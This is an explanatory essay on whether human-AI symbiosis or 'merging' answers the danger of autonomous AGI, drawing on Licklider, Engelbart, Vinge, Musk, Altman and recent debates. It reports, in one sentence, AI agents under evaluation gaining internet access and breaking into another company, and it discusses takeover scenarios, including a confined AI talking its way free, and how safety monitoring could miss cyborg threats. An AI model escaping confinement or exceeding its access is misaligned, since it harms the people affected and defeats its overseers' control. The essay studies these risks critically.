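# Human-AI symbiosis as an answer to autonomous general intelligence

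## What is human-AI symbiosis, and what problem is it meant to answer?

Human-AI symbiosis is a close, lasting working partnership between people and artificial intelligence (AI) systems in which each does part of the thinking. The American psychologist Licklider (1960) named the idea in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* and proposed it as a better way to do technical work. Some researchers and technologists now propose it as an answer to the danger that people will build machines more capable than themselves and lose control of them.

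The danger concerns autonomous artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches people across most intellectual tasks and pursues goals without a person directing each step. Its makers would have to align it, which means making its goals and behaviour fit what they, its users or humanity want. If they failed, the system could work against people and be as capable as they are. If it became a superintelligence, an intellect far better than the best humans in nearly every field, people could not match it. People could also lose the ability to steer their own future, which writers on the subject call disempowerment, without anyone wishing them harm. A state or company that can get all its work done by machines has less reason to keep its citizens or staff content.

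*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), an essay that the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge wrote for a NASA symposium, set out an early and blunt version of the worry. Vinge started from the statistician I. J. Good's argument in the 1960s that a machine better than any person at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a more intelligent successor, which could do the same. Good had added the condition that the first such machine be docile enough to tell people how to control it. Vinge thought it would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He argued that confinement would not work for long, because a machine that thinks a million times faster than its captors would have years of its own time to devise advice that would also set it free. Strict built-in rules would make a machine less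 able than one without them, so competition would favour machines without such rules. He expected laws against building these machines to fail too, because anyone who obeyed them would fall behind. The argument about competition is the strongest of these because it doesn't depend on guessing how a superhuman mind would behave. Vinge counted human extinction among the possible outcomes, and said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

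One response is intelligence amplification, which means using any technology to increase what a person can think through or solve, with the person still doing part of the thinking. How far this differs from handing the job over depends on coupling, the degree to which a person's thinking and an AI's processing depend on each other from moment to moment. Coupling is loose when someone assigns a report to an AI in the evening and reads it the next morning, and tight when they work through a proof with it line by line, each step a reaction to the last reply. Proponents hope that a tightly coupled person will keep supplying the goals and notice when something is going wrong, but whether merging with AI would remove the danger is disputed.

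### A word from biology

Biologists use "symbiosis" for any close and lasting association between two different kinds of organism, whether it helps or harms them. In a mutualism, both sides gain. Licklider's example was the fig tree and the wasp that pollinates it. The wasp's larva lives and feeds in the ovary of the fig, and the insect cannot eat without the tree, nor can the tree reproduce without the insect. In commensalism, one side gains and the other is largely unaffected, as when barnacles settle on a whale and are carried through water full of food. In parasitism, one side gains by harming the other. A tapeworm is a parasite, even though its association with its host is closer than that of most pollinators with a flower.

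The word "symbiosis" does not by itself imply benefit, and neither does closeness. Licklider quoted a dictionary definition, "living together in intimate association, or even close union, of two dissimilar organisms", and added the adjective "cooperative" himself. Two years later, the engineer Douglas Engelbart's *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962) explained Licklider's phrase as "mutually beneficial cooperation", which made mutual benefit part of the definition. A proposal for symbiosis therefore has to show that both sides benefit. Biologists have theories of what keeps a mutualism from sliding into parasitism, and a partnership between people and AI would need some equivalent.

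### From amplifier to partnership

The idea of amplifying intelligence is a little older than the idea of symbiosis with a computer. W. Ross Ashby was a British psychiatrist and a pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. His *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier* (Ashby, 1956) begins with the worry that people had built a civilisation beyond their understanding and that it was getting out of hand. He saw little hope in looking for a genius to fix this, since intelligence tests found few people with an IQ above 150 and none above 200. He wrote that the Romans had faced the same problem with muscle power. They might have thought of breeding stronger slaves, but the great gain came when James Watt turned to the power latent in nature. A workman whose own body supplies about a tenth of a horsepower, but who controls a thousand, has his power amplified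 ten thousand times. The same ratio applied to an average IQ of 100 gives an IQ of a million. That figure is rhetorical, since IQ scores rank people against one another and mean nothing at a million, but Ashby had a definite mechanism in mind.

He treated intelligence as selection. Producing possible answers is easy. By his calculation, the molecules in a cubic centimetre of air spell out a given thirteen-symbol equation more than a hundred thousand times a second, if one reads their turns to left and right as a binary code. A mathematician's contribution is to reject everything else. Selection can be amplified by doing it in two stages, so that a small selection in the first leads to a larger one in the second. Suppose a man knows two plumbers and decides to ring one of them, which is a selection of one bit. His secretary then picks that plumber's number out of 50,000 in the directory, a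 selection of 15.6 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 50,000).

Ashby wanted to do the same for economics. A person would name the conditions that a society should meet, which in his example were fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten crimes of violence a week and an income above £500 a year for every family. A machine coupled to the real economy would then keep forcing changes on it until all the conditions held. A small device called the Homeostat already worked on this principle. Its four linked units kept changing their settings, drawn from a table of random numbers, until four needles settled at the centre. The designer had not foreseen which settings would work.

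In this form of amplification, as Krippendorff explains in a short entry for a cybernetics reference site, people contribute by choosing the criterion and building the machine. The machine then works alone. By present definitions, the design is closer to autonomous AI than to symbiosis. It also has the full alignment problem, because a police state could satisfy all three of Ashby's conditions.

"Man-Computer Symbiosis", which Licklider published in March 1960 (some reference works wrongly give 1962), proposed that people and computers work on problems together. At the time, anyone who wanted something computed had to formulate the problem completely, take it to a programmer and wait. Licklider imagined a commander trying to direct a battle this way. The commander formulates the problem today and spends tomorrow with the programmer. Next week the computer takes 47 seconds to calculate an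 answer, which arrives as twenty feet of printed numbers and only suggests a tactic to simulate next. Licklider wanted computers to help while people were still working out what the question was, and to help with decisions that could not wait a week. Both required people and computers to interact much more closely than the machines of the day allowed.

Licklider's evidence that symbiosis would improve thinking came from a record he kept of his own working hours in the spring and summer of 1957. About 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think: searching, calculating, plotting graphs, and teaching an assistant to plot them. Once he spent several hours converting six sets of measurements of speech in noise into comparable form, then needed only a few seconds to learn what he wanted from them. He was also embarrassed to find that he chose what to work on largely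 by whether the clerical work was feasible. He admitted that observing only himself was weak evidence, but the proportion will seem plausible to most people who have prepared a data set.

The division of labour follows from the diary. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses, fix the criteria and judge the results. They would also handle situations that are individually too improbable to program for but together too likely to neglect. The computer would turn hypotheses into models and test them against data, run simulations, retrieve information and do the routine work between decisions. It would also do some diagnosis and pattern-matching, though Licklider gave it a "clearly secondary status" in those tasks. Pattern recognition has since become one of the things computers do best, so his list is a poor guide to who should do what today. He had some sense that it would date, since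 he wrote that people would set the goals "at least in the early years".

Licklider excluded two kinds of system from symbiosis. In the first, the machine only extends a person's arm or eye, and the person supplies all the direction. In the second, the machine does the job and people handle the functions that nobody managed to automate. He called this second kind semi-automatic and wrote that its operators are there "more to help than to be helped". Many modern systems that keep a human in the loop would be excluded for the same reason.

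Licklider expected the partnership to be temporary. He thought it entirely possible that machines would eventually outdo the brain in most of its functions, and he was willing to concede the distant future of thinking to "machines alone". Before then, he expected "a fairly long interim" in which people and computers would make the main intellectual advances together. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines by themselves would not do much thinking of military significance until 1980. Licklider reckoned that this left five years to develop symbiosis and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen might be ten or 500. He thought those years should be the most creative and exciting in human history. He did not discuss what would happen to people afterwards, and he did not offer symbiosis as protection against the machines that would follow.

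### Partner or tool

Engelbart, who worked at the Stanford Research Institute, credited Licklider with the phrase but described the system differently. He first observed that people who function in a modern society are already heavily augmented. Someone with a perfectly good brain but no acquaintance with that society could not drive through traffic or request a book from a library. Engelbart sorted what such a person lacks into language (the concepts and symbols one thinks with), artifacts (physical objects, from pencils to computers), methodology (procedures and strategies) and training (the practice that makes the other means usable). He called the combination of a person and these four means the H-LAM/T system, for a Human using Language, Artifacts and Methodology, in which he is Trained.

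Writing a memo draws on language, artifacts and methodology. The language includes the word "memorandum" and the notion of a formal package of information for particular readers. The pencil and typewriter are artifacts, and the order in which one plans, drafts, types and distributes the memo is methodology. A writer can plan and compose a short memo entirely in the head, but a complicated one goes back and forth between head and paper at every stage, through successive drafts. The writer decides which step comes next using what Engelbart called the executive capability, a mixture of habit, rules of thumb and intuition.

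A change in one part spreads to the others. Engelbart imagined a typewriter with a stylus that could copy passages out of old drafts, roughly what cut-and-paste does now. A writer could put down thoughts in any order and rearrange them later, and so follow more complex lines of thought. That might then make it worth keeping more elaborate files to draw on. Engelbart also tried making a tool worse by fastening a pencil to a brick. Writing with it was slower and less precise, and he asked how record-keeping, commerce and long written arguments would have developed if nobody had ever had a better pencil. This small demonstration illustrates how a tool affects which thoughts a person can practically pursue.

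Engelbart at first rejected the term "intelligence amplifier", which he traced to Ashby, because he did not intend to raise anyone's native intelligence. He accepted it on the understanding that the amplified intelligence belongs to the whole H-LAM/T system. A person who loses the artifacts therefore loses the amplification too.

*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026), a review of sixty years of work on human-AI collaboration, traces a lasting division in the field to these two texts, with Licklider treating the computer as a partner and Engelbart treating it as a tool. The original texts mostly support this reading. Licklider wanted people to think with a computer as they would "with a colleague whose competence supplements your own", and he hoped it would reveal flaws in their reasoning. Engelbart's main example is an architect working with a computer he calls the "clerk", which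 draws the hillside, keeps the lists and calculates that one window will reflect the sun onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. The architect makes the design decisions. But Tong overstates the contrast by calling Licklider's partnership "co-equal". Licklider also reserved the goals and the evaluation for people, and he differed from Engelbart over how much initiative the machine should have.

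That difference matters for safety because the main worry with a tool is what its owner wants, whereas a partner that takes the initiative needs something like aims of its own, which somebody then has to align. Tong describes the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman as the best-known modern advocate of treating AI as a tool. Shneiderman asks designers to stop picturing AI as a teammate and to build "supertools" that combine a high level of automation with a high level of human control. Tong gives the example of a digital camera, which senses the light and steadies the image by itself while the photographer controls the picture. The example is fair but easy, because the photographer is always the better judge of what the picture should be for.

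### Before, instead of, or alongside

Vinge was the only one of these early writers to connect amplification with the danger of superhuman machines. He thought amplification was very likely a much easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than pure AI, because the hardest development problems have already been solved in humans. In 1993 he estimated that a PhD with a good workstation could probably get full marks on any existing written intelligence test. His suggestions included human-computer teams in chess tournaments, a connection through the optic nerve that might carry a million bits a second, and biological improvement of the intellect.

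Current proposals still follow those lines. On the software route, a person thinks with an AI system through an ordinary screen, keyboard or microphone. The system is usually a language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to produce and respond to language. On the neural route, a brain-computer interface would carry the exchange more directly, by reading signals from the brain, writing signals into it, or both. Biological enhancement would raise human intelligence by changing the brain or the genome. It has the same aim as symbiosis but is an alternative to it, because it involves no AI as a working partner.

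Vinge had hoped to find amplification safer as well as easier, but he reported that he had not found it safer. One of his reviewers pointed out that amplifying individuals creates "a rather sinister elite". Vinge added that humans have evolved to see competition as deadly, and that a mind built from scratch might be kinder. All he felt sure of was that the proposals deserved consideration and might give people more options. His essay is speculative, but it shows that advocates of symbiosis have to argue that an amplified human would be safer with great power than a machine would.

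Proponents of symbiosis also have to specify what they are claiming, because "symbiosis is the answer" can mean at least three things. The first is that symbiosis will come before autonomous AGI. Licklider predicted this, but that order alone would not protect anyone after autonomous AGI arrived. It would improve safety only if people used the time before then for something, such as having AI-assisted researchers work on alignment, and if they had long enough to finish.

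Symbiosis can mean that people should build symbiotic systems instead of autonomous AGI. None of the four early writers argued for that. It is the only version that would remove the danger at its source, but it also requires the most, since everyone able to build an autonomous AGI would have to choose not to. Vinge's point about competition fully applies here. If the partnership were even somewhat slower or more expensive than a machine working alone, every company and government would have a constant reason to drop the human.

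It can also mean that symbiosis should develop alongside autonomous AI, which is closest to Vinge's own view. He wrote that he was not proposing to ignore AI research or give it less money, and he expected each line of work to be useful to the other. This version doesn't require a ban on autonomous AI, but it does require that people working with AI can compete with autonomous systems and continue to do so as those systems improve. Evidence that a language model makes a researcher more productive today gives some support to the claim that they can compete, but almost none to the claim that they will keep up.

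## Would merging with AI remove the danger from it?

Vinge hoped that amplified humans would be safer than machines, but he could not show it. Some later advocates go further and argue that an AI joined closely enough to a person is no longer a separate thing that could turn on that person, so the danger goes away. People in Silicon Valley call this joining "the merge".

### The argument

Elon Musk gave the best-known version of this idea in 2017, when the blogger Tim Urban interviewed him for *Neuralink and the Brain’s Magical Future*, a Wait But Why post about Musk's new brain-implant company. Musk wanted an implant to connect the brain to a personal AI system in the cloud. He thought people would experience that system as a third layer of their own minds, alongside the cortex, which does most of our deliberate thinking, and the limbic system, which produces urges such as hunger and fear.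 He expected people to say "I got it" when their AI solved a problem, just as they say "I'm hungry" rather than "my limbic system is hungry".

Musk thought everything depended on bandwidth, the rate at which information passes between brain and machine. He argued that someone typing with two thumbs is so slow that the AI will go its own way, and that the more separate an AI is, "the more likely it is to turn on us". A tightly coupled AI, he said, would not be "other". He expected that if people did not merge, they would be left behind as something like house cats, though he added that this was a good outcome.

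Sam Altman, who had founded OpenAI with Musk, argued for merging in *The Merge*, an essay from the same year. He reasoned that two species will fight if both want to be dominant and only one can be. He therefore called a merge "probably our best-case scenario". Otherwise, humans might turn out to be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" (a bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system). He thought the merge could take many forms, from electrodes in the brain to a close friendship with a chatbot.

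The idea returned to the news on 4 December 2026, when Vie McCoy, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned to work full time on what McCoy calls Coevolution. *OpenAI Researcher Resigns, Warns Humanity Could Be Ruled by Machines* (The Intellectualist, 2026) reported that McCoy suspects "we are on track for permanent human disempowerment". *Coevolution*, by the software engineer Joe Huffman (2026), reproduces more of the statement. McCoy does not expect mass extinction by default and proposes that people think of "p(zoo) rather than p(doom)". P(doom) is the field's slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity, and p(zoo) would be the probability that machines rule people and look after them well. McCoy wants the leading companies to pace their progress while people use neurotechnology to make themselves smarter, so that people can make a better-informed decision about recursive self-improvement,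 in which AI systems design their own successors.

None of the three wrote the argument out in full. With the missing steps filled in, it goes roughly like this:

1. People will build AI far more capable than themselves, because nobody can stop everyone who wants to.
2. If that AI is separate from people, its goals may conflict with theirs, and people would lose.
3. An AI coupled tightly enough to a person is part of that person, so it has no goals that conflict with the person's own.
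4. Enough people can merge in this way before separate superintelligence arrives.
5. A world of many merged people is safe, because they would keep one another in check and could defend themselves against any AI that stayed separate.

If the premises hold, merging would remove all or most of the danger. Musk claimed less. When Urban asked whether an implant would be enough, given how much faster computers think, Musk replied that it would not solve all problems but was "directionally correct". McCoy doesn't rely on the first premise, because a call to pace AI makes sense only if somebody can pace it.

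### Is superhuman AI coming whatever anyone does?

In 2015 Musk told Urban of AI that "we shouldn't build it". Two years later he had concluded that his warnings had no effect and that he might as well help develop AI in a good way. Altman wrote in 2017 that the process "probably cannot be stopped". Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* agrees for a political reason, arguing that effective limits would require government surveillance and coercion on an unprecedented scale. It predicts that people will take the gamble and will need a faster "fusion of man and machine" to keep their grasp on the world.

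The premise looks weaker now than it did in 2017, partly because of what its advocates have done since. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI development. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on the leading laboratories to improve their models more slowly. According to *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2026), Altman and Musk quickly added their names. Goertzel thinks the call was never going to work, and the White House pushed back against it.

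Slowing AI development is not the same as stopping it, so none of this refutes the premise. But merging only has to be better than doing nothing if superhuman AI will arrive on a fixed date. If people can delay it, merging has to be a better use of the extra time than working on how to align AI from the outside.

### Does the danger come from separateness?

Altman's point about two species assumes that the AI would want to be dominant. Given that assumption, the point is nearly true by definition, since only one species can be. But many separate parties don't compete for the same position, and whether an AI would compete with people depends on its goals. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that has warned about AI for two decades, gives a different reason for expecting trouble. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Problem* that a superintelligence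 is very likely to pursue goals, and very likely to have the wrong ones if people build it with anything like present methods. On their account, the trouble comes from how people build the system, and connecting it to somebody's brain afterwards would not change that.

Joining two systems also doesn't end conflict between them. Urban's own example is a person whose limbic system pushes them to procrastinate while their cortex pushes them to work.

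The separation between people and AI matters more for McCoy's worry than for Musk's. If someone aligned a superintelligence and it governed people kindly and well, they would be safe and comfortable but have no say. The Intellectualist compares this with Alexis de Tocqueville's 1840 description of an authority that provides for its citizens' every need and keeps them in perpetual childhood. Giving the machine good goals would not prevent this, because the problem is who decides. Musk could call the house cat's life a good outcome because he was comparing it with extinction, but McCoy wants to avoid that life. This is the best reason anyone has given for wanting people to become more capable themselves even if alignment succeeds.

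### Somebody has to align the part

The argument depends most on its third premise, that an AI coupled tightly enough to a person has no conflicting goals. If the AI in Musk's third layer has goals slightly different from its owner's, the owner is no safer than someone using the same AI through a screen, and is probably worse off because this AI is connected to the brain. Musk infers that the AI is on your side because it is part of you, but this doesn't follow, since a tumour is also part of the body it harms. To make a merged system that serves the person, its makers would first have to build an AI whose goals fit that person's, which is the alignment problem that merging was supposed to avoid.

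Altman's essay has the same gap. He wanted "one team where all members care about the well-being of everyone else". An AI that cares about everyone's well-being is an aligned AI, and Altman doesn't explain how joining the team would make an AI aligned.

Altman does give an example, but it counts against him. He thought the merge was already a few years old in 2017, because phones direct what people do and social media feeds determine how they feel. The algorithms behind the feeds pursue whatever aim their creators give them, in ways no human could work out. Altman said he found them very hard to resist. He had become "extremely addicted to the internet", was angry and unhappy more often, and felt he had lost his attention span. This is fairly tight coupling by the standards of ordinary technology, since the feed and its reader adjust to each other all day. Yet as the coupling tightened, the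 feed continued to serve the company that owned it rather than the reader.

Musk's comparison with the brain has a similar problem. He said the AI would stand to the cortex as the cortex stands to the limbic system. Urban's article also discusses how a brain interface might resolve conflicts between the cortex and the limbic system. Moran Cerf, whom Urban consulted, suggests separating the pleasure of eating chocolate cake from the eating, so that the body receives nutrition tailored to the individual while the brain receives the experience of cake. This serves the cortex's goal of eating healthily, but the limbic system gets only the pleasure signal, without the cake. If the AI is to the cortex what the cortex is to the limbic system, people should expect it to treat their considered wishes the same way, by giving them the experience of having those wishes fulfilled without fulfilling them.

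In *Phase Lock*, a manifesto for brain-computer interfaces, Saturnin Pugnet (2026) tries to explain where the alignment would come from. Pugnet distinguishes "alignment-by-control", which constrains a machine from outside, from "alignment-by-integration", which couples human values and intentions to it directly. Pugnet thinks control can work for a few years but only integration will last, and proposes, in part, training AI systems on brain signals so that they learn what people want directly instead of inferring it from what they write and do.

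Better data about human wishes could help. But a system can use exact knowledge of what someone wants to manipulate them, as a confidence trickster does. Brain signals would also record every wish, including, in Urban's example, the wish for a ninth Starburst in a row. Something would still have to decide which wishes count and care about them.

### Would a part be easier to align than a whole?

Advocates have a better reply, which is that an AI component could lack the properties that make an autonomous system hard to align. A pocket calculator needs no alignment because it has no goals. An autonomous system pursues goals over long periods, remembers what it has done, and acts in the world without asking. An AI component could instead respond to one step of a person's thinking at a time, keep nothing afterwards, and affect the world only through what the person chose to do. The person would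 supply the goals and the memory. Even if training had left the component with some odd tendencies, it would have few opportunities to carry out a plan of its own, and its makers would have less to get right.

Huffman has roughly this intuition. He has sometimes wished for a mathematics coprocessor connected to his brain, and he would refuse an internet connection.

The reply may well be correct about modest components, but it rescues the argument for merging only if several other things are also true. The first is that an AI can be extremely capable without having goals. Bensinger and colleagues think a superintelligence is very likely to be goal-oriented. One reason it might be is that solving a long problem involves keeping an aim in view, dropping approaches that fail, and working out what the next step requires. If they are right, a component without goals would be less than superintelligent,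 and its user would be competing with systems that had no such limit.

The component would also have to do without memory, but Musk's third layer is a customised system that is always present and as familiar as one's own urges. Urban expects it to argue with its owner about strategy at work. A system like that has to know its owner well and hold something like a position. The component that would be easy to align is therefore a poor candidate for merging, because a system people could merge with is close to being a whole agent again.

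Even a system with no memory can have a steady bias, as a loaded die does. If a component leans slightly towards one kind of answer, its user will remember the answers, build on them, and ask the next question accordingly, so over a year the bias could build up in the user. The reply therefore holds only if the component has no consistent slant on matters that affect what its user wants. Ensuring this is still an alignment problem, though a smaller one.

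Finally, the person has to be able to notice when something is wrong, and merging makes that harder. Someone who reads an AI's answer on a screen knows where it came from and can doubt it. Musk's version deliberately removes that cue by making the answer arrive as the person's own thought. Urban, who is enthusiastic about brain interfaces, points out that a hacker who could write information into the brain might change a person's vote or identity without the person knowing. He calls that paragraph the scariest in his article. A misaligned AI component would already have the access that the hacker has to break in to get.

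Urban also struggled to hold on to the idea that the AI would be him. It made sense to him one night while he was rereading Musk's quotes, but no longer did the next day. Musk may be right that users of a real implant would have no such difficulty. But an AI could feel like part of its owner without serving the owner's interests, and a component that felt completely like oneself would be the hardest kind to question. The reply is a good argument for giving people capable but limited components that they can inspect and argue with, which would be a coupling well short of a merge.

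### Can enough people merge in time?

Musk told Wait But Why in 2017 that an implant was eight to ten years from being usable by people with no disability, which would mean between 2025 and 2027. The technologist Ramez Naam thought it might be fifty years before people started getting interfaces for reasons other than disability. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (January 2026) announced an investment in a new company whose "long-term mission" is to bridge biological and artificial intelligence. The investment was part of a seed round, the first stage of a start-up's funding. *Pacing the Frontier* says that the leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. On these timelines, automated AI research would arrive before implants for people without disabilities, unless someone slows AI development.

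Altman's looser definition makes it much easier to merge in time, since more or less anyone can become close friends with a chatbot today. Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* objects that this "doesn't sound like a true merge", citing personal acquaintances who have intimate relationships with AI and have not merged with anything. The objection is fair. An advocate can define merging so that it will happen in time, or so that it might change whose side the AI is on, but it's hard to see how one definition could do both.

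### Other people's machines

Even if merging with AI worked perfectly for some people, the autonomous systems that others run would still be there. Suppose, for illustration, that a hundred groups each run an autonomous system with an independent 1 per cent chance a year of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is then 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. If fifty of the groups switch to merged systems that never fail, the chance falls to 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40 per cent. If ninety switch, it is still about 10 per cent. A group that switches gets no more protection than anyone else, so it has little reason to accept a slower or more expensive system for safety's sake.

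The threat from other people's systems is now real too. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes how, in 2026, hundreds of agents that OpenAI was evaluating gained access to the internet and broke into another company.

Musk argued that merged people could defend themselves. He told Urban that it's fine if everyone comes from Krypton, but a problem if only one person is Superman and has Hitler's personality. As Urban explains it, if millions of people each controlled a small share of the world's AI, no single person could easily do mass harm, and the AI itself would be widely distributed and varied in its goals.

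This assumes that defence is about as easy as attack. If one successful attack is enough to cause a disaster, adding more capable people adds potential attackers, and the defenders have to stop every one of them. It also assumes variety, which is doubtful. If a few companies supplied the AI layer for billions of people, one flaw, or one instruction from an owner, could affect all of them at once, and they could hardly check one another. Musk's offer was for "everyone who wants to have this AI extension". People who did not want it, or could not get it, would depend on the goodwill of those who had it, much as a house cat depends on its owner.

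### When the person is the danger

The discussion so far has assumed that the human half is safe. Vinge's reviewer had already worried about "a rather sinister elite", and Davidson, Finnveden and rosehadshar (2025) make that worry more precise in *AI-enabled coups*. They start from the standard story, in which people develop a superhuman AI that is misaligned, seeks power and seizes it for itself. In their version, a small group controls the AI, and the AI seizes power for that group. They consider this about as important as takeover by AI and much more neglected. Perfect alignment does not prevent it, because the AI does what its controllers want. A merged person is a group of one, and if the merge has worked as planned, the AI cannot even hesitate independently of that person.

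Jaisen Soundar and alkjash apply the worry directly to symbiosis in *Cyborg Takeover* (7 December 2026), a post they label "paranoid speculation". They use "cyborg" for a human and an AI that think together in a highly integrated way, and they argue that cyborgs will probably reach dangerous levels of capability before AI does alone. If a person can still supply anything that the best AI lacks, the pair will pass any given capability threshold first, including the threshold for doing great harm. Earlier writers had mostly discussed how to use the period when cyborgs are more capable than AI alone for good.

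Soundar and alkjash open with the proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, which Levent Alpöge announced in November 2026 after working with Anthropic's model Claude. They were surprised that OpenAI did not get there first. Mathematicians generally considered OpenAI's model better at research, and in one public tally it had about four times as many results. OpenAI also had a professional mathematics team, while Anthropic appeared to have only Alpöge, working in his spare time.

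The example supports them if the pairing made up the difference. But it is one case, and to know what the human added, someone would have to test the same model on the same problem without the human.

Soundar and alkjash also argue that safeguards meant only for AI systems are insufficient for cyborgs. Their claim is plausible. A company that tests what its model can do unaided will underestimate what it can do with a skilled partner. Monitoring for departures from instructions won't detect a danger when the AI is following them. Switching off the AI still leaves a person who has the plan and can look for another model. Some safeguards would still help, though, because they are already aimed at people. For example, developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and a refusal stops a cyborg as well as it stops anyone else. A tighter merge would weaken that protection, since an AI that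 is part of someone has no separate standpoint from which to refuse.

Their last claim matters most for Coevolution. Even if AI research paused, they write, cyborgs could keep becoming more capable as more people adopted existing models and the interfaces improved. McCoy plans to slow AI development while enhancing people. For Soundar and alkjash, this would let cyborgs, the dangerous systems, keep growing while everyone watched the AI models. The two positions could be compatible if somebody also monitored and restrained the enhanced people, but McCoy's published statement includes no proposal for that. Huffman is similarly sceptical of the plan because he does not see how anyone would create and enforce guardrails to keep it from sliding into doom or zoo.

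### Gradual enhancement and alien minds

In *Humanity's End* (2010), the bioethicist Nick Agar argued against radical enhancement and took on four transhumanists (people who favour using technology to go beyond ordinary human limits). One of them, James Hughes, now accepts much of Agar's argument but applies it to a different target in *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans* (2026). According to Hughes, Agar held that people's values depend on the kind of being they are, and that radically enhanced beings would come to see their interests as separate from everyone else's. Agar also held that even if these beings meant well, their abilities would be so far beyond ordinary comprehension that other people would live under their rule, and that nobody is obliged to create such beings.

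Hughes thinks this description fits superintelligent machines closely but enhanced humans badly. Human enhancement has been continuous, and people adopted fire, eyeglasses, vaccines and cochlear implants without becoming a new species with its own interests. A woman who receives a neural prosthesis for dementia, and later a gene therapy that slows her ageing, still votes, pays taxes and grieves, and "is still someone's daughter". Enhanced people arrive one at a time through medical systems that democracies can regulate, whereas he sees superintelligent machines as arriving all at once, built for profit and opaque even to their makers. Possible machine minds also vary far more than the minds that mammalian evolution has produced. Hughes therefore proposes a cautious "immigration policy" under which a machine mind would start with no legal standing but could earn it as people came to trust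 it.

This is a good case for enhancing people slowly, but whether it supports a merge is less clear, because merging is another way of letting in the machine mind. Hughes's examples are devices and treatments that restore or extend what a person already does, and a superintelligent layer with views on strategy would be something different. Hughes also thinks enhanced people stay tied to everyone else because the change is gradual. McCoy, however, wants people to become superintelligent themselves if anyone is going to build superintelligence. Because capable AI is already here, that would have to happen fast, and Agar's original warning was about fast, radical enhancement.

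Hughes also gives some evidence against his own reassurance. He says the dangerous posthumans of today are billionaires, whose money buys them surveillance, political power and control of information, and who "already see their interests as separate from ours". Billionaires are also somebody's sons and daughters, and they vote and grieve like everyone else. If wealth can still detach people from the common interest, a large enough gain in intelligence might too.

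### Who would merge, and into what?

In *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, Émile Torres (2026) attacks the ideal itself. Altman wrote in May 2026 that OpenAI wanted to build tools "to augment and elevate people", and "not entities to replace them". Torres compares this with Altman's older statements, including his 2016 remark to *The New Yorker* that he would love the "full-on-crazy version" of the merge, uploading brains to the cloud.

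Torres asks who would own the computers that such minds ran on, and who would get to merge. Torres says the technology's billionaires will never let the masses join them. That is mostly a judgement about their character, and one could reply that companies have so far been eager to sell AI to as many people as possible. Ownership is the harder question, and it doesn't depend on anyone's character. Musk's third layer also runs in the cloud. Whoever owns those machines could change the layer, raise its price or switch it off, and the customer would lose part of their mind.

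Torres also argues that uploaded people would be a new species. They would have no bodies, would not age, and could share memories so freely that individuals would dissolve into a hive mind. The hive mind is a guess, and nearly all the experts Urban consulted about brain interfaces expected technology to keep making people more individual. But uploaded people could be a new species even if they remained individuals. If the biological people die and digital successors carry on, humanity has survived the arrival of superintelligence only if the successors count as humanity. A person who doubts that an upload of their brain would be them has no reason to see uploading as a rescue. The objection applies much less to implants, and hardly at all to someone working with a language model at a desk.

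## How can a person think with a language model without handing over the task?

NicholasKees and janus (2023) wrote *Cyborgism* for alignment researchers on the forum LessWrong, to explain how a person could think closely with a language model and still be the only one directing the thinking. They expected that, unless people coordinated, a powerful autonomous agent would eventually take control of the future from humanity, and they wanted to get as much useful thinking as possible out of language models before then. They used "cyborg" more narrowly than Soundar and alkjash did, to mean a person and a model whose joint thinking follows only the person's preferences.

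### The case against building research assistants

In early 2023 OpenAI planned to hand more and more alignment research to AI assistants, with people mostly overseeing them. NicholasKees and janus thought this would bring the danger closer. They focused on base models, which have learned only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a vast body of text. A base model makes a poor assistant because it doesn't keep to a goal, becomes incoherent over a long document, and lacks information about its situation, such as today's date, unless its input supplies it. Its errors also compound, because a wrong answer makes the text resemble other texts that contain wrong answers, so further wrong answers become more likely.

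Building an assistant requires fixing these flaws, but a system that can hold on to a goal, keep track of a long task, recognize its situation and recover from its mistakes is close to being an autonomous agent. NicholasKees and janus applied the same reasoning to two designs that people often consider safer: a "genie" that carries out one order and waits for the next, and an "oracle" that only answers questions. A good oracle has to try to be right, break a question into parts and stay on track through many steps of reasoning, so building one requires nearly the same fixes.

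They also thought the timing was bad. Assistants would be useful only for narrow tasks until someone made the repairs, and by the time assistants became really useful, a dangerous agent would be close. They added that an agent brings its own preferences into the research. This causes no immediate problem if the preferences match the researcher's, but they are hidden in a neural network and affect which thought comes next in ways nobody properly understands.

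### A simulator of possible texts

Their alternative depends on a different picture of the base model, which janus had set out in September 2022 in the essay *Simulators*. A person supplies the opening of a text, and the model predicts ways it might continue. *Preface to simulacra and simulators* compares the model to a simulator of a market or an ecology. *Janus' Simulators*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains the essay's claim that a model like GPT is not an agent, a genie or an oracle.

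At each step the model gives every possible next token a probability. A random draw weighted by these probabilities picks one, and the model repeats the calculation with that token added to the text. Two runs from the same opening soon diverge. For example, a conversation between two physicists might become a quarrel in one run and a confession in the other. A physicist in the text may have goals and argue hard for them, but the model would write the opponent's lines just as readily, and on this view it has no preference about who wins.

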